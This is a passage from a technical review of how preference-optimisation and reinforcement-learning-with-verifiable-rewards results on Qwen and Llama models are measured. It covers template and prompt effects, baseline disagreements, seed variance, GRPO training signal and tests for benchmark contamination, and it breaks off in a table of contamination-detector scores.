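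Much of ORPO's lead over DPO on the pretrained-only Mistral comes from IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions. That model scored only 3.4% before preference training. ORPO raised the score to 28.4% and DPO to 11.1%, and this 17.3-point gap accounts for about 2.9 of the 4.8 points between their averages. The pretrained-only Llama 3 began at 29.0% and had less room to improve. A supervised term may help most where earlier fine-tuning has left a model weak at following instructions, although the instruction-tuned models were also trained on different preference pairs.

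The ranking also depends on the measure. Meng and colleagues found that ORPO scored slightly lower than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with the pretrained-only Mistral (14.7 against 15.1). When they added a supervised term to SimPO on the instruction-tuned Llama 3, the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate fell from 53.7 to 41.4, but its GSM8K score rose from 55.7 to 64.1.

### Eight losses trained on the same pairs

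Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* by keeping the preference pairs fixed across models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat, then trained them on UltraFeedback with eight losses, tuning each loss separately for each model. They also trained two Qwen2.5 models on pairs of maths solutions.

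Four of the losses, including DPO and SimPO, are pairwise, meaning they depend only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The other four are pointwise and push each score up or down separately. The table averages over the four losses of each type.

| Base model | Measure | Pairwise | Pointwise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval 2 | 11.0 | 10.5 | +0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 27.7 | 22.6 | +5.1 |
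| Qwen2.5-7B | Six maths benchmarks | 29.7 | 28.8 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Six maths benchmarks | 32.3 | 30.8 | +1.5 |

Pairwise losses had a larger advantage over pointwise losses on the bigger model in both families. The bigger Llama model also gained more from training overall, but that doesn't fully explain the difference, because the advantage rose from about 8% of the average pairwise gain on the 3B model to 29% on the 8B model. The Qwen evidence is weaker because the average advantage grew by less than a point, although every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss at 14B, while the two groups overlapped at 7B.

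Gorbatovski and colleagues explain the pattern by what the model has to learn under each type of loss. If the scores of both answers to a request rise by the same amount, a pairwise loss doesn't change, but a pointwise loss usually does. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the model's capacity to adjust the overall level of scores for each request. In simulations with tiny neural networks, the two types did about equally well when the network was very small, pairwise losses did better at intermediate sizes, and the gap closed once the network was large enough to both adjust the level and tell the answers apart.

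On this account, how much the choice of loss matters depends on the model's capacity relative to the difficulty of the task. Results on an easier task, summarising Reddit posts, are consistent with this: Llama 3.2 3B won more than 90% of comparisons when trained with seven of the eight losses, and 87% with the eighth. But a ceiling on the score would produce the same pattern.

With separate tuning, SimPO's lead over DPO mostly disappeared. SimPO scored 0.8 points higher than DPO on Llama 3.1 8B, but 0.9 lower on Llama 3.2 3B and about 1.3 lower on both Qwen models. Part of the earlier lead may have come from how Meng and colleagues tuned DPO. They tried $\beta$ values from 0.01 to 0.1, but the best value for Llama 3.1 8B in the later study was 0.003.

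The best margin also varied between models. It was $0.8\beta$ for Qwen2.5-7B and $0.05\beta$ for Qwen2.5-14B, although the search at 7B didn't go below $0.1\beta$. Removing a tuned margin would be a large change for the 7B model but a small one for the 14B model, as on Mistral.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also varied the amount of supervised fine-tuning before preference training. They fine-tuned seven versions of Llama 3.1 8B on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat. The win rate after preference training more than doubled when the share of UltraChat rose from 3% to 5%, and 10% gave nearly the same result as the whole dataset. Pretraining and the preference pairs were the same throughout, so a modest amount of earlier fine-tuning can greatly change what a preference objective achieves.

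### Training without the rejected answers

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) compared DPO with supervised training on the preferred answers alone. Two instruction-tuned Llama models were trained on the same UltraFeedback pairs, in which models weaker than Llama 3 had written both answers.

| Average over eight benchmarks | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
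| Before training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Preferred answers only | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

Both models got worse when trained to imitate answers weaker than their own, but both improved slightly when trained with DPO to prefer a weak answer over a weaker one. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pushing down the rejected answer, because supervised training also lacks DPO's reference model and weighting.

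The result might differ on a weaker base model. In a simpler test, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on answers with different numbers of bold section headings. Before training, the model wrote 5.9 headings on average. Supervised training on answers with nine headings raised this to 24.6, while training on answers with three lowered it to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two raised it to 81.1. Supervised training increased the number of headings only when the examples had more than the model already wrote, so the same preferred answers could improve a weak model and harm a strong one. Ablating the rejected answers could then lead to opposite conclusions on the two models, as negative-only training did in RLVR on different tasks.

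Geng and colleagues also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an openly documented model built on Llama 3, to prefer answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model over answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The resulting model performed as well as the official Tülu 3 model, whose developers had used much stronger models to write and judge its preference pairs. All three of these base models descend from Llama 3, which limits how far the result generalises.

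### Separating the model from the pairs

The table shows how much the preference pairs can matter when the model is fixed. It gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates for the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B after DPO on different sets of pairs. The UltraFeedback result is from *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (Jang, 2024), and the others are from Meng and colleagues.

| Pairs | Win rate |
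|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 26.0 |
| UltraFeedback, with answers from other models | 25.1 |
| The model's own answers, ranked by PairRM | 40.3 |
| The model's own answers, ranked by ArmoRM, a stronger reward model | 48.2 |

The same objective on the same model either had no effect or added 22 points, depending on the preference pairs. Different teams ran the experiments in the second and third rows, so tuning may account for some of that gap. The 8-point gain from a better ranking comes from a single team.

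The choice of preference pairs can also change the measured effect of a term in the objective. Jang's method reduces the influence of the reference model on pairs that the base model ranks wrongly. It beat DPO on this Llama model by 9.1 points with UltraFeedback pairs and by 3.3 points with pairs of the model's own answers. The contrast is only suggestive because Jang took the second DPO score from Meng and colleagues, but a reader could easily mistake a contrast like this for a difference between base models.

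To find the cause of the reversal on Mistral, a team could train both versions of the model on both sets of pairs, with and without length normalisation in DPO, for a total of eight runs. If length normalisation helps with the UltraFeedback pairs on both models and hurts with the sampled pairs on both, the cause is the data. If it instead helps one model and hurts the other, whichever pairs are used, the cause is the model's earlier training.

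Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in preference training is a counterpart to using spurious rewards in RLVR. Geng and colleagues did this on Llama 3.1 8B, using pairs of its own answers and the weaker 3B model's. Training the model to prefer its own answers raised its average score from 63.9 to 64.3, and training it to prefer the 3B model's answers lowered the score to 63.2. Running the same control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B would show whether that model also gains from misleading preferences, as it did from misleading rewards.

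## Ruling out faults of measurement and tuning

An ablation can give different results on Qwen and Llama even when the term in the objective has the same effect on both. The prompt may suit only one of the models, one run may have had almost no training signal, or the researchers may have tuned the method on one family and reused the settings on the other. Checking the scores first makes sense because retesting an untrained model takes far less compute than repeating a training run.

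### The chat template and the starting score

A chat template wraps a question in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's answer should begin. Instruction-tuned models have learned from text in this form, but pretrained-only models generally haven't. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how the template affects MATH-500 scores before any reinforcement learning. They tested each model with and without its official template. They also compared greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, with the average score of 16 randomly sampled answers.

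| Model | Greedy, no template | Greedy, template | Sampled, no template | Sampled, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 72.2 | 50.6 | 68.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.6 | 40.0 | 66.2 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 83.6 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.8 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 38.8 | 39.6 | 38.2 |

The template lowers the scores of the two pretrained-only Qwen models by about 20 to 28 points and those of the instruction-tuned models by less than 5. Mingqi Wu et al. conclude that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is adaptation to the template. Leaked benchmark questions may also contribute to the high scores without the template.

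Shao and colleagues' starting score of 49.4 for this model is close to the scores with the template. The next table compares the scores their runs reached against two higher starting scores, the 72.2 above and the 64.3 from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025). That paper tested many published models with one standard procedure.

| Reward | Score after training | Gain over 64.3 | Gain over 72.2 |
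|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.5 | +14.2 | +6.3 |
| Majority vote | 76.5 | +12.2 | +4.3 |
| Incorrect | 73.5 | +9.2 | +1.3 |
| Random | 70.8 | +6.5 | −1.4 |
| Format | 63.2 | −1.1 | −9.0 |

Random rewards achieved 74% of the gain from correct rewards. That share falls to 46% if the untrained model's score is taken as 64.3, and to nothing if it is taken as 72.2. The difference between the two trained runs stays at 7.7 points, because the starting score cancels out. A term effect, which is a difference between trained runs, is therefore safer to rely on than a gain over the untrained model.

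Comparing versions trained with and without a term isn't completely safe, because one version may learn the answer format faster than the other. Suppose a term only helps a model adapt to the template. Training with the term recovers all the points lost to the template, and training without it recovers half. Under greedy decoding, the term would then add about 14 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 2.4 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It would seem to improve reasoning only on Qwen, although it didn't improve either model's mathematics.

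### Filler text as a prompt

The wording of the prompt matters too. Shao and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts, one of which was "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text. They also recorded the share of responses with an answer that the grading program could read. The last column divides the score by that share, which gives the accuracy on readable answers if the program marked every other response wrong.

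| Prompt | Score | Readable answers (%) | Accuracy on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4 | 78.9 | 63 |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8 | 72.1 | 77 |
| From *A Sober Look* | 61.6 | 93.1 | 66 |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, a set of published training runs | 63.2 | 85.4 | 74 |
| Placeholder text | 68.8 | 84.1 | 82 |

The placeholder text raised the score by 19.4 points over Qwen's default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards did. Formatting explains only part of this gain, since accuracy on readable answers also rose by about 19 points. Although Shao and colleagues found that other random text did not always help, the result shows that this model's score can rise by a large amount without any learning.

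They then trained the model with each prompt. Runs with the default prompt, the "Math Problem:" prompt and the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt ended at similar scores, although they had started as much as 14 points apart. Two teams using different prompts could therefore produce similarly good models but report gains that differ by about 14 points.

Researchers also need to save the exact text that reaches the model. Shao and colleagues point out that the Qwen2.5-Math template inserts Qwen's default system prompt whenever the user supplies none, so a team that believes it tested without a system prompt may have used one.

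### Published baselines that disagree

Starting scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH-500 also vary. Shao et al. report 36.8, Haoze Wu et al. report 32.5, and Mingqi Wu et al. report 38.2 to 43.6 depending on the setting. Haoze Wu et al.'s full DAPO run raised the score to 38.6, which is lower than the starting score in three of Mingqi Wu et al.'s four settings.

The same problem affects their ablation on Qwen2.5-7B. They measured gains from a starting score of 40.8, which made each half of the objective seem to achieve over 90% of DAPO's gain. Measured from 66.2, the sampled score without a template, DAPO gained 4.8 points, positive-only training 4.1 and negative-only training 2.5. With 500 questions, differences this small could easily be chance, so the experiment is much weaker evidence about the two halves than it first appears.

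Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including those on spurious rewards and one-example training. They compared the reported starting scores with Qwen's official figures or with Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, and found that most of the papers had used starting scores well below these. In several papers, the trained model scored lower than these sources reported for the untrained model. Chandak and colleagues list unsuitable prompt formats, weak answer extraction, poor sampling temperatures and short length limits among the likely causes of the low starting scores.

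Comparing scores from different evaluations can also mislead. An evaluation that raises the base model's score by 15 points might raise the trained model's score by the same amount, leaving the gain from training unchanged. Checking this requires testing the model before and after training in the same set-up, so Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual model answers. Shao and colleagues, the Spurious Rewards team, link to released models in a later post, which should make the test possible for their work.

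Chandak and colleagues argue that training should at least beat a few worked examples, and their argument still holds despite this objection. If an untrained model can match the trained model's score with a better prompt or some examples, that score is poor evidence that training improved reasoning. They concede that comparing a trained model without examples to an untrained model with examples is not entirely fair.

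Better baselines don't remove the whole gain from reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues used a single procedure to evaluate Qwen2.5-Math-7B and three published models that other teams had trained from it. The original model scored 64.3 on MATH-500, and the trained models scored 76.5 to 79.4. These gains of 12 to 15 points are about half of the 29.1 points that Shao and colleagues report for correct rewards.

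The trained model and its baseline also need the same evaluation budget, because a model allowed more attempts or longer answers has an advantage unrelated to training. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) lists unequal budgets among the reasons that many reported gains are unreliable. It also warns that training can make a model answer confidently where it previously abstained, and the extra guesses can raise its score.

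### Variation between evaluation runs

Even with a fixed prompt, the same model can score differently from run to run. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed that determines which answers the model samples. Scores varied by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 points on AMC 2023, which have only 30 and 40 questions. They recommend at least ten seeds on benchmarks this small.

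In their results, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between seeds. If a team tests four models once each and all of them vary this much, the difference between two term effects has a standard error of 9.6 points. Testing each model with ten seeds reduces this to about 3 points. On MATH-500, the same model's standard deviation was only 0.3 points. These figures exclude variation between training runs.

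Open-RS is a set of models trained from this one, and its developers reported improvements of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks. But in Hochlehnert and colleagues' tests, the three Open-RS models averaged 28.9 to 31.3 on AIME 2024, which was not a statistically significant improvement over the original model's 28.7.

Other settings produced changes of similar size:

- Varying the sampling temperature between 0 and 1 changed accuracy by up to 15 points.
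- Varying top-p, which cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling, changed it by up to 8 points.
- Moving to a different computing cluster changed AIME 2024 scores by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another, even after averaging over seeds.
- Switching evaluation software left one model at 26.6 on AIME 2024 and moved another from 22.2 to 17.7.

The software result may be an example of false base-model dependence, since the change affected one model and not the other. It may also be noise, because 4.5 points is less than one and a half questions and the averages cover only three seeds. Either way, a team should score every version of every model with the same software and hardware, rather than take some scores from earlier papers.

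### Whether the run had a training signal

If the scores are sound, the next thing to check is whether the model had anything to learn from. GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that all earn the same reward. Suppose the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$ and writes $G$ independent answers. The chance that they are all right is $p^G$ and the chance that they are all wrong is $(1-p)^G$, so the share of groups with mixed rewards is

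$$
1-p^G-(1-p)^G
$$

| Chance of a correct answer | 8 answers | 16 answers | 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 98% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 81% | Over 99% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 15% | 47% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a model that is right 99% of the time also has mixed rewards in only 8% of groups of eight. With the same questions and number of steps, a model that is right 40% of the time gets more than twelve times as many useful groups as one that is right 1% of the time. If neither version of the weaker model learns anything, the measured effect of the term will be near zero whatever the term does.

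Average accuracy can hide this problem. If a model always solves half of the training questions and never solves the other half, its average is 0.5 and the formula gives 99%, but no group is mixed. Because the formula is concave, the true share of mixed groups cannot exceed the value it gives at the average accuracy. A team should therefore count the mixed groups during training instead of estimating them from a benchmark score.

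Random rewards don't have this problem, because $p$, the chance of a reward, is the same for every model. When $p$ is one half, nearly every group is mixed. On a weak model, a random-reward run may therefore receive many large updates while the correct-reward run receives hardly any. The two runs then differ in how much the model trained as well as in which answers earned a reward.

In Haoze Wu et al.'s training on logic puzzles, some updates had no mixed groups. DAPO normally discards groups with identical rewards and samples more questions, but they limited sampling to two batches per update. When neither batch contained a mixed group, which usually happened early in training, they used the second batch anyway.

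With eight answers per puzzle, and if the training puzzles are as hard as the test puzzles, the models' starting test scores imply that at most about 11% of Qwen's groups and 6% of Llama's would contain both right and wrong answers. Both models still learned, but Qwen may have finished ahead partly because it received more signal early on. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Qwen learns better from the same signal.

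Partial credit can help. Mingqi Wu et al. trained models on arithmetic problems whose answers are long decimals, which the models almost never matched exactly. They replaced the right-or-wrong reward with one that depends on the distance between the model's answer $a$ and the correct answer $b$:

$$
r = 1-\tfrac12\min(|a-b|,\,1)-\tfrac12\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+10^{-6}},\,1\right)
$$

If the correct answer is 100, an answer of 100.2 gets a reward of about 0.90 and an answer of 110 gets 0.45. Nearly every group now contains different rewards. But this changes the objective, so a comparison between base models must use the same reward function for all of them. Sampling more answers per question keeps the objective closer to the original but takes more compute. Giving the weaker model easier questions also restores the training signal, but then the models train on different data.

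### Settings carried from one family to another

A run can have plenty of signal and still fail because its settings suit a different model. Shao and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ for all ten base models in their main experiment, and Haoze Wu et al. used 1 × 10⁻⁶ for most runs on both of their base models. Using one setting makes the runs easy to compare, but it doesn't show whether Llama would have done better at another rate. This is a concern because, in the preference experiments, a high learning rate lowered Llama 3's maths accuracy far more than Gemma 2's.

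A fairer design uses the same learning-rate search for every base model, with and without the ablated term. Tuning only the full objective favours the term, since the best learning rate may change when the term is removed. The searches also need to be the same size, because trying more settings raises the best score by luck. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of five equally good settings will score about 2.3 points above average by luck alone. Choosing settings on separate questions and then repeating the chosen run with new seeds removes most of this advantage.

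The limit on answer length can also favour one model. Hochlehnert and colleagues list published evaluations with limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. They found that lower limits reduced accuracy, by amounts that varied between models and benchmarks. During training, a model that reaches the limit before giving its answer normally earns no reward, even if its reasoning was sound. A training term that merely shortens answers will then help a model that writes long answers and do little for a concise one. Recording how often each version reaches the limit would reveal this.

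Giving every model the same prompt can also favor some models over others. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did worse without their templates, while pretrained-only Qwen models can do better without one. They recommend choosing the sampling settings separately for each model and then keeping them fixed across tasks. For an ablation, the team should choose the prompt before training and use it for both versions of that model. Scoring the finished models with a second prompt would show whether the term's effect depends on the choice of prompt.

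The starting models may also differ in their stage of training. Haoze Wu et al. compared the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-7B with the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so either model family or instruction tuning could explain a difference between them. Adding the pretrained-only Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would separate the two explanations in principle, but it might not work in practice. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 1.6% on MATH-500 when Mingqi Wu et al. tested it with greedy decoding and no template, so it might produce few mixed groups, which contain both correct and incorrect answers. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct barely improved in Shao et al.'s runs, even with correct rewards.

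### Symptoms and checks

| Symptom | Likely fault | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The starting score is far below other published scores for the same model | Template, prompt or answer extraction | Score the untrained model with and without the template and with worked examples, and count unreadable answers |
| Only pretrained-only models gain, mostly in the first few dozen steps | Training taught the answer format | Score all versions, trained and untrained, with the prompt that suits the untrained model best |
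| The term effect changes when the team tests the same models again | Too few questions or sampled answers | Use at least ten evaluation seeds on small benchmarks, with the same software and hardware |
| Even correct rewards bring no gain | Few mixed groups, or a model near its ceiling | Count the mixed groups, then change the difficulty or sample more answers |
| One model often reaches the length limit | Cut-off answers that count as wrong | Raise the limit for both versions and compare again |
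| The term helps only the family on which its developers tuned it | Settings carried over to the other models | Run the same search on each model, with and without the term |
| A pretrained-only model from one family gains and an instruction-tuned model from another does not | Family and training stage changed together | Add the missing version of each model, if correct rewards can improve it |

The first three checks need no new training if the team has kept its trained models. If the difference between base models disappears during these checks, the team does not need to run the rest.

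## Testing whether the benchmark was in the training data

If Qwen and Llama still respond differently after the checks on measurement and tuning, the benchmark may have been in the earlier training data of one of them. Qwen2.5 was almost certainly trained on many of the questions in MATH-500 and in older AMC and AIME exams. It is much less certain how much of the gain from random rewards comes from that earlier training.

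### How a leak can make a random reward look useful

A model can memorise an answer and still fail to give it, for example because its reasoning goes wrong. Training that makes the model recall such answers more reliably will raise its score without making it better at mathematics.

In an invented example, a model has memorised the answers to 200 of a benchmark's 500 questions but answers only half of those 200 correctly. It solves 40% of the other 300 by reasoning. Training with random rewards makes it recall all 200 answers and changes nothing else. Training with correct rewards also makes it recall all 200, and raises its success rate on the other 300 to 50%.

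| Training | Score on the leaked benchmark (%) | Score on new questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44 | 40 |
| Random rewards | 64 | 40 |
| Correct rewards | 70 | 50 |

Random rewards appear to add 20 points, although the model has learned no mathematics. The leak also makes correct rewards look less valuable than they are, since they beat random ones by 6 points on the leaked benchmark but by 10 on new questions. A model that had memorised none of the benchmark would not gain from random rewards on either set, so the leak alone could produce a contrast like the one between Qwen and Llama.

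Random rewards could bring out memorised answers through GRPO's clip, if the clip favours tokens to which the model already gives high probability and memorised answers consist of such tokens. Mingqi Wu et al. support this account with the probabilities of the digits in the model's answers to 100 MATH-500 questions. These were high both before and after random-reward training, while on generated arithmetic problems they were more spread out. But a model that has just worked through a solution also gives its result a high probability, so this measurement can't separate memory from reasoning.

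### The partial-prompt test

Nobody outside Alibaba can search Qwen2.5's training data, so researchers have to look for signs of a leak in what the model writes. Mingqi Wu et al. tested whether it could complete benchmark questions from their opening words. The procedure needs no training:

1. Cut each question off after 60% of its length.
2. Give the model the first part without a chat template, and let it continue with greedy decoding.
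3. Count how often it reproduces the rest of the question exactly, and how often its continuation contains the right answer.
4. Do the same with a benchmark newer than the model and with a model from another family, to see how often a model can guess the ending.

The table gives the percentage of questions each model completed exactly. The May 2025 version of LiveMathBench has 100 questions.

| Model | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveMathBench |
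|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 54.6 | 42.2 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2 | 33.7 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 32.0 | 41.0 | 23.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guessing can't plausibly explain the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which completed more than half the MATH-500 questions word for word but none of the questions in the two newer sets. When given the first 80% of each question, however, Llama completed 17.8% of MATH-500, and both Llama and Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 5% of LiveMathBench. Some short endings are therefore easy to guess, so giving the models 60% of each question is a better test than giving them 80%.

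One MATH-500 question asks how many whole numbers $n$ greater than 1 make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power. Mingqi Wu et al. gave two models only the first 40% of the question, "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B generated the exact remainder of the question, including $2^{24}$, and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question about divisors, added five multiple-choice options and picked one.

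Nothing in the opening of the question suggests $2^{24}$, so the question must have been in Qwen's training data. Qwen could still have worked out the answer rather than memorised it, because the solution is short once the full question is written out. $n$ must divide 24, which has eight divisors, and leaving out 1 gives seven.

Accuracy on partial questions gives further evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly when given 60% of each question, compared with 72.2% when given the full questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.4% on the partial questions, but this is little evidence about memorization because it scored only 1.6% on the full ones. Its instruction-tuned version is a better comparison. It fell from 43.6% to 15.0%, keeping about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three quarters.

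The AIME results distinguish memory from ability more clearly. On the 2024 exam, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered four of the 30 questions correctly whether it saw all of each question or only 40%. On the 2025 exam, it answered five correctly when it saw the full questions and none when it saw 60% or less of each. The model evidently remembers some of the 2024 questions and can also solve some new ones.

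The test can miss a leak when the model has been fine-tuned. Qwen3-8B, which has been fine-tuned, completed 5.8% of MATH-500, close to Llama's result, while the pretrained-only version completed 32.0%. Fine-tuning teaches a model to respond to a text instead of continuing it, so a fine-tuned model may fail to complete problems it has memorized. A team that wants to use an instruction-tuned model should also test the pretrained-only version if the developer has released it.

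### Training on generated arithmetic

Evidence of a leak doesn't show that the leak caused the gain. Mingqi Wu et al. reasoned that if random rewards worked because Qwen was good at mathematics, they should also work on questions Qwen could not have seen. They therefore wrote a program that generates arithmetic problems, called RandomCalculation.

The program starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. To build an expression with $i$ steps, it takes one with $j$ steps and one with $i-1-j$ steps and joins them by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. One five-step problem is

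$$
45^2-\frac{94}{6}\Big/\left(\frac{76}{4}\Big/\frac{19}{5}-35^3\right)+81^2\approx 8586.000365
$$

Each level of difficulty, from one step to 20, has 1,000 problems. Mingqi Wu et al. trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on 700 five-step and 700 ten-step problems, and held out 300 of each for testing. They scored answers with their partial-credit reward, which depends on how far the answer is from the correct one.

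The model improved steadily with correct rewards and eventually scored higher than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and brought at most small gains, which faded when the problems went from five steps to ten. Inverted rewards, which favour wrong answers over right ones, quickly ruined performance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct also needed correct rewards to improve, though it never beat its own best of 16.

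Mingqi Wu et al. conclude that the gains from spurious rewards on MATH-500 come from leakage, not from strong mathematical ability. Their experiment counts against the idea that random rewards improve Qwen on mathematical tasks in general. It is weaker evidence for leakage, because it changed several things besides removing the leak.

The most important change was in the task. Much of the difficulty in a competition problem is finding an approach, and the calculation is often short, whereas RandomCalculation has an obvious approach but requires a long calculation without a slip. Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards strengthen useful habits that Qwen already has, such as reasoning in Python code. The model can't run that code, so the habit might help it organise a competition problem but do little for a division with eight decimal places. A flat result on arithmetic is therefore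 consistent with both explanations.

The correct rewards also changed to give partial credit, while the random rewards were still 0 or 1 with equal probability. In the example above, a model that ignored the middle term and answered 8586 would get a reward of 0.9998. Shuffling the partial-credit scores among the answers to each question would be a better control, because the random rewards would then have the same spread as the correct ones.

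The inverted reward adds little to the argument, because rewarding a model for any wrong answer should damage it whether or not the benchmark leaked into the training data. It is harsher than the incorrect reward that had helped on MATH-500, which rewarded one specific wrong answer that was often close to the correct one.

Mingqi Wu et al. also measured how much the text of the model's responses before and after training overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. After random-reward training, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and about 0.25 on arithmetic, which they interpreted as a sign that the model was retrieving memorised solutions. But correct rewards gave a similar contrast, 0.56 on MATH-500 and about 0.2 on arithmetic, so most of the difference between the tasks probably comes from the kind of text each one calls for.

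New competition questions, or old ones with different numbers, would be a fairer substitute than arithmetic. Changing the numbers changes the answer but keeps the method and approximate difficulty.

### Looking for memorised answers inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of benchmark leakage in the model's internal activity. They compared the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained on spurious rewards, and repeated some of the tests on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B.

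They first measured perplexity, which is high when the model finds a text surprising. For an answer of $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$ to a question $x$, it is

$$
\text{PPL}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right)
$$

A model that gives every token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, and higher probabilities give a lower perplexity. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's perplexity on the correct answers to MATH-500 fell, while its perplexity on the full text rose. For Llama and OLMo, both rose. Qwen's perplexity on LiveMathBench stayed high.

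Yan and colleagues then found evidence tracing the change to the feed-forward blocks in layers 18 to 20 of the model's 28. Researchers think these blocks store much of a language model's factual knowledge. When the team put the original weights back into those blocks, accuracy on the MATH-500 questions they had classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%. Accuracy hardly changed on questions the model had answered correctly all along.

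The result depends on how the leaked questions were chosen. A question counted as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which assumes the conclusion being tested. Questions near the edge of the model's ability would also change from wrong to right, and would be the first to change back after any disturbance. The labels also seem unstable, since the original model answered 78% of these questions correctly in the same experiment, even though it was supposed to get them wrong.

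Yan and colleagues treat MinervaMath, a set of 272 quantitative questions, as contaminated. Restoring the layers' original weights lowered accuracy on its "leaked" questions by 16 points, more than on MATH-500. But in the partial-prompt test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of the 272 questions. Either that test missed a leak, or the layers do something besides retrieving memorised answers.

A more selective experiment by Yan and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the proposed shortcut contributes. They trained a simple classifier to recognise signs of leakage in layer 19, and halved the activity of 50 neurons in that layer whenever it flagged a question. It flagged 79 of 128 MATH-500 questions whose answers had gone from wrong to right, but only three of 330 questions from four newer or less familiar sets. Weakening the neurons made 19 of the 128 answers wrong again.

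The other 109 answers stayed right. The 19 that changed amount to 3.8 points on a 500-question benchmark, while all 128 amount to 25.6. The leak could account for more than 3.8 points, because the intervention only weakened the neurons and memorised answers may also be stored elsewhere. Still, most of the gain has no demonstrated link to the shortcut.

The pattern appeared only partly in Qwen3-8B. That model could complete old questions from their openings, and some of its layers changed in a similar way. But training strengthened its recall less, and copying activity from the trained model into the original one gave results more like those for Llama and OLMo. Those two models showed no sign of the shortcut, but they had also gained almost nothing from spurious rewards, so there was no improvement for a shortcut to explain. A more informative control would be a model that improves under spurious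 rewards without having seen the benchmark.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, where it showed no sign of having memorised the questions. Its answers improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. If they are right, spurious rewards can raise a score without memorised answers, and the same process could account for part of the gain on MATH-500.

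### How later training hides a leak

A base model may have been through reinforcement learning before a team downloads it, and this can remove the traces that detectors look for. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* by leaking benchmark questions deliberately. They split six benchmarks in half, fine-tuned a model on one half of the questions with worked solutions from a stronger model, and checked whether ten detection methods could tell the two halves apart.

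The table shows AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen leaked question higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. A perfect detector gets 100% and guessing gets 50%. The values are averages over the six benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after a short GRPO run on unrelated questions.

| Detector | What it measures | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Probability of the response compared with a reference model | 87.3 | 63.6 |
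| Min-K% | Probability of the least likely fifth of the tokens | 84.9 | 67.8 |
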